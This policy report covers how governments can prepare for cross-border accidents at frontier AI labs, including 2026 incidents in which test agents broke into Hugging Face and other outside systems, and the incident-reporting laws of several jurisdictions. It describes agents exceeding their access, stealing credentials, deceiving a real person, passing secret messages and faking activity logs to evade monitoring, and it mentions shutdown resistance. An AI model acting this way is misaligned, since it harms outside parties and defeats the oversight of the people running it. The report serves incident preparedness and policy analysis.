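# How governments can prepare for accidents at AI labs in other countries

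## What is an AI lab failure, and how could it harm another country?

An AI lab failure is an unintended event at a frontier AI lab that harms or endangers outsiders. Frontier labs are the companies and institutes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model under test might get out onto the open internet, for example, or a thief might copy a model. Labs have already had accidents, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few countries host a frontier lab, but people almost everywhere use the labs' products, and their hospitals, banks and ministries run on software that the labs' models could damage.

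The effects of a lab failure on other countries are called spillover. Preparing for spillover is largely a problem of information, because the people who first see the failure usually work for a private company, and that company may have no duty to report it to the foreign governments that must protect their own public.

### What a lab makes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how labs build a model in stages. In pre-training, the lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are called the model's weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the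 result is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run.

The lab then refines the model and connects it to other software. If that software includes tools for tasks such as browsing the web, storing information and controlling a computer, the result is an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

Labs also test models and use them internally before outsiders get access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers know little about how labs develop and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those used internally. A failure can therefore involve a system that no foreign government knew existed.

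### Five routes across a border

An AI lab failure can most directly harm another country through the internet. Testers usually try to keep an agent inside a closed environment, but if that environment has a gap, or if they gave the agent live access to make the test realistic, it can log into or damage a computer in any country. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Neither the agent's operator nor the underlying model is known. Nothing ties that case to a lab, and it harmed one person, but a government whose power company had trouble with a stray agent would start from much the same position, seeing the effects without knowing who was running the agent.

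Thieves can also take the model itself abroad. Suppose a group copies the weights of an unreleased model that is good at breaking into computers, runs it on rented servers in a second country and uses it to extort hospitals in a third. The lab cannot switch that copy off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model runs where no one is monitoring it. The same is true of a stolen copy. The lab may well notice the theft but never see the harm, because it happens outside the lab's systems.

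A fault in a model that a lab serves worldwide can harm people in other countries even if the model is never stolen and never escapes the lab's control. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, and a bad update to a popular model reaches users in every country at about the same time. The nearest precedent is a non-AI failure in July 2024, when a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A faulty AI update might be harder to spot. If an update caused a coding assistant to write a subtle security hole into its users' programs, nothing would crash, and the programs would go into service with the hole undetected.

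A leak of information from a lab can be enough to harm another country. AI systems can find weaknesses in software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. A lab that tests such a system may end up with a list of unrepaired flaws. If the list leaks, every country that uses the software is exposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system whose skill at cyberattack calls for continuous monitoring. Biological weapons are a similar worry. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

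Finally, another government may mistake an accident for an attack. In the classic case, on 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system wrongly reported five incoming ballistic missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds (The Independent, 2025). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the computer and did not report the alarm to his superiors, although the rules required him to. For AI, the evidence so far comes from exercises. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation that gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, then added signs of foreign interference. Exercises cannot show how likely such a mistake is, but one could plausibly arise because an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a foreign network leaves traces much like a spy's.

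### When nobody can switch it off

An agent that gets onto foreign computers may still be easy to stop. If engineers shut it down within the hour, the event is a lab failure but falls well short of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for cases in which nobody controls an AI system, or a group of them, any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on this definition.

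Gruetzemacher also warns that researchers have not agreed on one definition and that other frameworks use broader ones, so two officials using the term "loss of control" may mean events of very different sizes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, also says that current capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent support. It also describes growing evidence of behaviours that undermine control, such as resistance to shutdown. The February report drew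 on evidence published before December 2025. Because the field moves so fast, governments should treat the finding that systems lack the necessary capabilities as out of date until a newer assessment confirms it.

### Accident, misuse and the words for severity

Lab failures are accidents. A criminal who uses a properly working chatbot to write a scam is misusing it, which is a different problem with different remedies. Two cases are harder to classify. The first is theft of a model's weights, which counts as a lab failure because the lab did not intend it, even though the thief did. The second is a model that works against its own operators. Gruetzemacher calls this "adversarial" and keeps the word "accidental" for systemic causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. This report counts both adversarial and systemic failures if they begin at a lab, because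 no human intended the outcome.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, who found that existing definitions of an "AI incident" differ on whether to include deliberate misuse. Definitions also differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

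Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on high-risk technologies to argue that accidents will happen however careful labs are. In a system with many interacting parts, failures can combine in ways no one foresaw, and if the parts are also tightly coupled, people have little time or slack to catch the error. Adding fast, unpredictable agents to such a system makes both problems worse. The argument is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often accidents will happen. Most of the incidents Jackson lists as signs that this is happening, such as agents wiping company code, occurred at firms that use AI rather than at labs.

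In the first hours, distinguishing an accident from misuse may be of little practical use. Gomez and colleagues considered making intent a criterion for passing an incident up to the international level, but dropped it. Responders can rarely establish intent that early, and the international rules on disease outbreaks apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out seems right for the decision to send a warning, though a government that receives one and suspects an attack will still want to know whether the incident was deliberate.

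In a 2025 explainer for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, Nguyen distinguished AI incidents from emergencies and crises by severity. An incident, in ordinary use, is a single event that harms people or could have. Global Biz Outlook's opinion piece *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* describes an emergency as severe harm across borders that exceeds one country's capacity to respond. The Future Society uses "crisis" more broadly, for severe harm across a whole society. One faulty agent on a foreign server is an incident. If the same agent disables payment systems in several countries and their own teams cannot cope, that is an emergency. It becomes a crisis once shops close and people stop trusting the banks.

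Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The British think tank Chatham House says that whether an incident leads to better governance depends partly on whether people come to see it as an isolated failure or as a crisis.

### Host state and affected state

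The host state is the state with legal authority over the lab where the failure began. An affected state is any state where people feel, or may later feel, the effects. The host state is often affected too, but the hard case is an affected state that has no legal authority over the lab.

The affected country starts with little information. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry": for most types of AI incident, the developer holds almost all the early evidence but has the least institutional incentive to report it. The affected country sees only the resulting harm. Even then, according to The Future Society, investigators often cannot determine which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. The government of the country hosting the lab may know little more, unless its laws require the lab to disclose what it knows.

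An affected state also has limited authority. The foreign lab has the logs that would explain the failure and the engineers who could halt the model. The state can give orders to companies and network operators on its own soil, but it generally cannot compel a foreign lab to hand over records or stop a test. It can ask the host state to compel the lab. Acting alone against computers abroad would violate another country's sovereignty. Gruetzemacher treats such a violation as the alternative to coordination when an AI system has become entrenched in several countries.

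Without a plan, a country may fail to use even the powers it has. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that Australia's crisis framework assigns leadership by type of hazard, and that AI incidents do not fit neatly into any of the types it lists. China, by contrast, included AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

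### How far the comparison with a radioactive plume goes

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. A reactor accident can send radioactive material across a border to people who have no control over the plant, but a few hours' notice lets them shelter or keep contaminated food off the market. States concluded a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986 for this reason. Early notice of an AI lab failure would also help, because a country that knows which software flaw has leaked can repair or disconnect the vulnerable machines before anyone attacks them.

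The differences from nuclear accidents mostly make AI accidents harder to prepare for. A radioactive plume moves with the wind over hours and days, whereas an AI agent can reach a server on another continent in seconds. Radioactive material also thins out as it spreads and decays with time, while a model can be copied to a thousand computers without getting weaker, and the copies do not decay.

Detection may be the most important difference. Any country with the right instruments can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, even if the host state doesn't admit to one. A lab failure gives off no such signal. The affected state sees a crashed server or a stolen password, which ordinary bugs and criminals cause every day. Reactor isotopes also leave little doubt about what kind of event produced them, while the victims of a lab failure may not learn for weeks, if ever, that AI was involved.

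An AI failure is in one respect easier to contain than a plume of hazardous material, because a lab can withdraw a faulty update for all its users at once. The lab can do this only while it controls the model, so it can't withdraw a stolen copy.

### The steps of a response

Researchers who study AI incidents borrow their sequence of response steps from computer security. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, containment, removal of the cause (which he calls eradication or threat neutralisation) and recovery. He notes that this list closely follows the standard American guide to handling cyber incidents.

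For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and copy itself onto servers in two other countries. Detection means somebody notices, perhaps a lab employee who sees odd network traffic. Verification means confirming that the alarm is real and that an AI system is responsible, which is hard without the lab's records. Containment means stopping the spread, for instance by disconnecting the infected servers from the network, and it can happen before anyone has found every copy or understood what went wrong.

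Next, responders must remove the cause before they reconnect the servers, because a surviving dormant copy would start the incident again. An affected state can clean the machines on its own territory, but the lab has to close the gap in the test environment, under whatever pressure the host state can apply. Some failures may also move faster than people can make decisions, as Gruetzemacher points out, and then only measures prepared in advance will work in time. Recovery, the repair of damaged systems and services, falls largely on the country where the damage is, whoever was at fault.

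## What accidents have AI labs had so far?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several lab failures in which models acted outside their test environments, on other people's computers and websites. The damage was modest. The cases are useful because both companies published enough detail, including dates, to establish when somebody first noticed a problem, when the victims heard about it and, partly, which governments heard about it.

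### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers that run the live service of Hugging Face, an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release.

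Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion from earlier that week and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

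OpenAI needed four more days to make the connection. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own research network, which nobody yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

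There had been signs of trouble before the alert on 19 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a piece of shared internal software. They took the software offline and tightened the controls. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

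OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not understood the significance of what colleagues saw in May, so the warning stalled inside the company before any outsider could have acted on it. The sequence also complicates any rule that sets a deadline based on when a lab discovers an incident, because OpenAI's discovery could plausibly date from late May, 27 June, 5 July, 19 July or 20 July.

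The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Tampering would have been far more serious for other countries, because developers everywhere download those models. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. In its timeline, it mentioned Hugging Face machines in four regions but did not say which countries they were in.

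In an update on 28 July, a week after the first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay for the intrusion and another as storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly, but it did not name the services or say where they were based. In August it named Modal, a cloud company, as the host of a customer's application that an agent had broken into, but it did not name another affected service.

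It is unclear whether any authority outside the United States received a direct warning. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement, which could have been American, French or both. In its technical report, OpenAI says its initial response involved lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two outside research groups, Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised software. OpenAI mentions no government body in that account, but it may still have told one. France had an interest in the case because Hugging Face has an office in Paris, but there is no good evidence on whether anyone informed the French authorities.

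At least one foreign government body followed the case through public announcements. On 31 July Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin relaying OpenAI's news that the incident had affected more organisations than the company first reported. The bulletin appeared 18 days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. The delay did little harm in this case, but a warning that late would be of little use if the agents were still active.

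The clearest government reaction came from the US Congress, where Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and gave the break-in as an example of the problem. Under the bill, large developers would need a way to slow down or switch off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Its reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the incident the sponsors cited. This gap may exist because the draft was dated 13 July, before the intrusion was public. The White House was already working on a voluntary framework for advanced models under an executive order from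 June, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

### The dispute over OpenAI's openness

OpenAI's first statement did not say when the intrusion happened or mention the warning signs in May and June. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points.

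OpenAI replied that its review was still under way, and it had contributed to Hugging Face's report. OpenAI published its own technical report 36 days after the first announcement. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent study of how the models had behaved. OpenAI's report provides much of what the critics asked for. It is detailed and includes embarrassing facts, such as the decision in June to let the test continue.

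The complaint about timing is stronger. A government that wanted to know in late July whether its networks were at risk had a short statement, a few bullet points and the victim's report. It couldn't have learned from OpenAI how long the agents had been active. Some delay is reasonable, since investigators need time to get facts right and publishing details of an unrepaired flaw can help criminals. But a lab could still share dates and the addresses of affected systems with governments in confidence.

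OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" and set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes address the stage where the warning stalled. OpenAI did not mention informing governments in its summary of the changes.

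### The Irregular tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its past cybersecurity tests for similar failures, starting two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic counts these runs as three incidents, one for each organisation.

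All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic thought the test environments had no internet access and told the models so, but the environments were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same explanation but relies on Anthropic's statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

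In the most serious incident, a model obtained a company's credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model put harmful software online for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and a security company lost credentials as a result. In the third, a model compromised one company's application after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic did not name the victims or their countries, but a scan that wide probably reached more than one country.

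The earliest of these events happened in April and had gone unnoticed for at least about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and tried to reach the victims on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything, even though one model had taken live data and another had stolen credentials. Anthropic's post does not mention telling any government.

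Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a fourth incident, from January, involving the same contractor. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR to review. The July search had missed the incident because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases of similar or greater severity, and said it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

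Anthropic argues that its cases differ from OpenAI's and resulted mostly from how people had set up the tests. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's used an open connection and had instructions describing everything they could reach as part of a simulation. This is a fair argument about the models, although in one incident the model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The distinction matters less to the victims, because a company whose data an agent has taken needs to know what the agent took and how to shut it out either way.

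### An accident at a government testing body

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also had an accident. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice in such tests but no longer is. The broadcaster KRDO reported that the tests had also involved OpenAI models and that the behaviour included deception aimed at a real person. The institute said there was no evidence of real-world harm.

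This incident was not strictly a lab failure, because it began at a public institute in Britain that was testing an American model. The British government's testers held the records and the American developer was the outsider, which is the reverse of the usual situation. Governments that test foreign models can thus learn about dangerous behaviour first-hand, but they can also cause an accident that another country needs to hear about.

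### Anthropic's October report and the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

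Here, unlike in the earlier cases, the company says it told a government. It briefed the White House on the cases that involved US agencies and notified each agency. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. The host government therefore learned which of its own agencies were affected, but if any of the other websites were abroad, that country's government could not have learned this from the public report.

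One agency, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department didn't know about it until Anthropic got in touch on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that date.

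Anthropic itself had found the tip in its test logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Novaknown is a minor news site, so this date is less certain than the others. Anthropic had begun its search in July, five days after the tip was sent, but that search covered only cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a routine exercise in using websites.

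Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police were actually called 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

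### How long each warning took

The table leaves out the British case, which did not begin at a lab. It counts the Hugging Face delays from 11 July, the first day of the break-in, and from 19 July, the day of OpenAI's alert.

| Incident | From event to detection by the lab | From detection to telling the victim | From detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
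| Irregular tests, first three incidents | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days, but longer for one victim | 6 days |
| Irregular tests, fourth incident | About 6 to 8 months | No later than 9 September | Between 9 and 39 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

For every incident in the table, noticing the failure took longer than disclosing it, so a legal deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident would not have shortened most of the delay. Closer monitoring of tests would have shortened it more. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was assessing its own system, and it already knew what to look for.

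The times in the Hugging Face row look short partly because of when the count starts. If it started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet, detection would have been almost immediate and public disclosure would have taken about eight weeks.

Victims were not a reliable source of warning either. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, caught the intruder within days. The Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. A government that relies on hospitals or small firms to raise the alarm should expect them to perform more like these three than like Hugging Face. The most effective warning may have been OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, which led a competitor to find three incidents within three days.

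The delays in the table are probably shorter than those of lab failures in general, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Failures that nobody has noticed yet have longer delays, which no one can measure. The incidents also come from two American companies that chose to search their records and publish what they found. A lab that never checks its records has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than one that checks hundreds of millions of them.

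Nobody can work out from these cases how often such accidents happen. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in about one of every 23,500 test runs, while the British institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one of every five. The two figures measure different behaviour under different conditions. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's search missed at least one case.

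The cases also cover a narrow range of accidents. All involved agents that reached outside systems over the internet, and none involved stolen model weights or a faulty update sent to millions of users. The companies could stop the tests whenever they chose, and admitting to the incidents mainly embarrassed them. A lab that had lost control of a model, or that faced large claims for damage abroad, would have stronger reasons to stay quiet, and its government might also have reasons not to warn other governments.

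## What must a lab report to its government, and how soon?

Labs disclosed most of the 2026 accidents voluntarily. Their legal duties depend on where they develop and sell their models, and the laws differ most over whether a lab must report an accident that has not yet hurt anyone. The European Union, California and China have reporting rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local notes. Under current AI laws, an American lab therefore reports a domestic accident to a state office, which is not responsible for foreign affairs.

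### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If an American lab covered by the Act has an accident, the EU's 27 member states, which might be affected, can get a report directly from the lab without waiting for the US government.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property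 or the environment. The definition covers only harms that have already happened, so it leaves out near misses.

Article 73 has its own deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for, such as hiring or policing. Most lab failures would fall under Article 55 instead.

The deadlines for Article 55 come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show equivalent compliance some other way, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that signed have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and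 fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the lab learns that its model was involved.

The five-day category expressly includes the theft of model weights. The Code covers more than the Act's definition, because a theft can be a serious breach before it causes any harm. A lab that has not signed the Code could argue that it owes no report until one of the harms in Article 3(49) occurs.

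The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained that power in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Act's coverage is weak for models that a lab uses only internally. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI might have claimed this exemption for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would have been harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, counting from the day investigators found the stolen credentials. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped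 Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not identify them.

Article 78 allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement.

### California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

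- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

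A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

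Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

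The law covers models used only inside a lab, because a model counts as a frontier model once its developer has trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the public can use it. A lab reporting an incident must state whether it involved internal use. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. The computing threshold is a crude measure, though. If a lab trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law encourages but doesn't require it to report accidents with that model.

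The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this law if they fail to.

The Hugging Face break-in was the first real test of these definitions, and the law did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED, this is because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

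The second half of that explanation is doubtful. The exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. Mission Local reports that METR found agents leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs during the test, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. The state may still have been right, because the law also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. But the decision probably depended on that requirement, which leaves a good deal to the judgment of the lab deciding whether to report.

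Mission Local also mentions that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Senate Bill 53 did not require a report of that incident either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

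Once California has a report, the office or the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. They cannot get the report through California's public records law either, because these reports are exempt. From January 2027 the office will publish annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information, but these would come too late to help anyone protect a network. A warning to another country would therefore have to go through the federal government, and this law does not require California to tell the federal government or the federal government to tell anyone else.

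### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

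The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition matters because a lab can take weeks to reach a formal conclusion, as OpenAI did. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define "discovering".

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also give the office the names of three people who can answer questions from it or other government bodies. This takes little effort and could save hours in an emergency.

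New York's office may choose to send reports to "other governmental entities", considering factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. The act does not define that phrase, so it could include a foreign government, though a state financial regulator would probably prefer to leave that decision to federal officials.

The two states' laws also differ in which labs they cover. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit and may apply to developers elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

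Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law that also includes incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### China

China's main rule for chatbots and similar products is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the country's internet regulator issued in 2023. Article 14 requires a provider that finds unlawful content to remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says that this duty is about controlling information and has no direct link to catastrophic failures. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a lab is still testing internally. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service.

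China's general cybersecurity rules may matter more for lab failures. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have had to report within one hour. Whether an incident counts as serious depends on factors such as the economic loss and the sensitivity of the stolen data.

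In September 2025 a national standards committee also issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents, including model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend continuous automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but carry no penalties of their own.

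### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab must report | Serious harm; under the Code, also serious security breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Unlawful content; serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Promptly" for content; usually 4 hours for cybersecurity |
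| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | Internet regulator and other authorities |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service under the Interim Measures |
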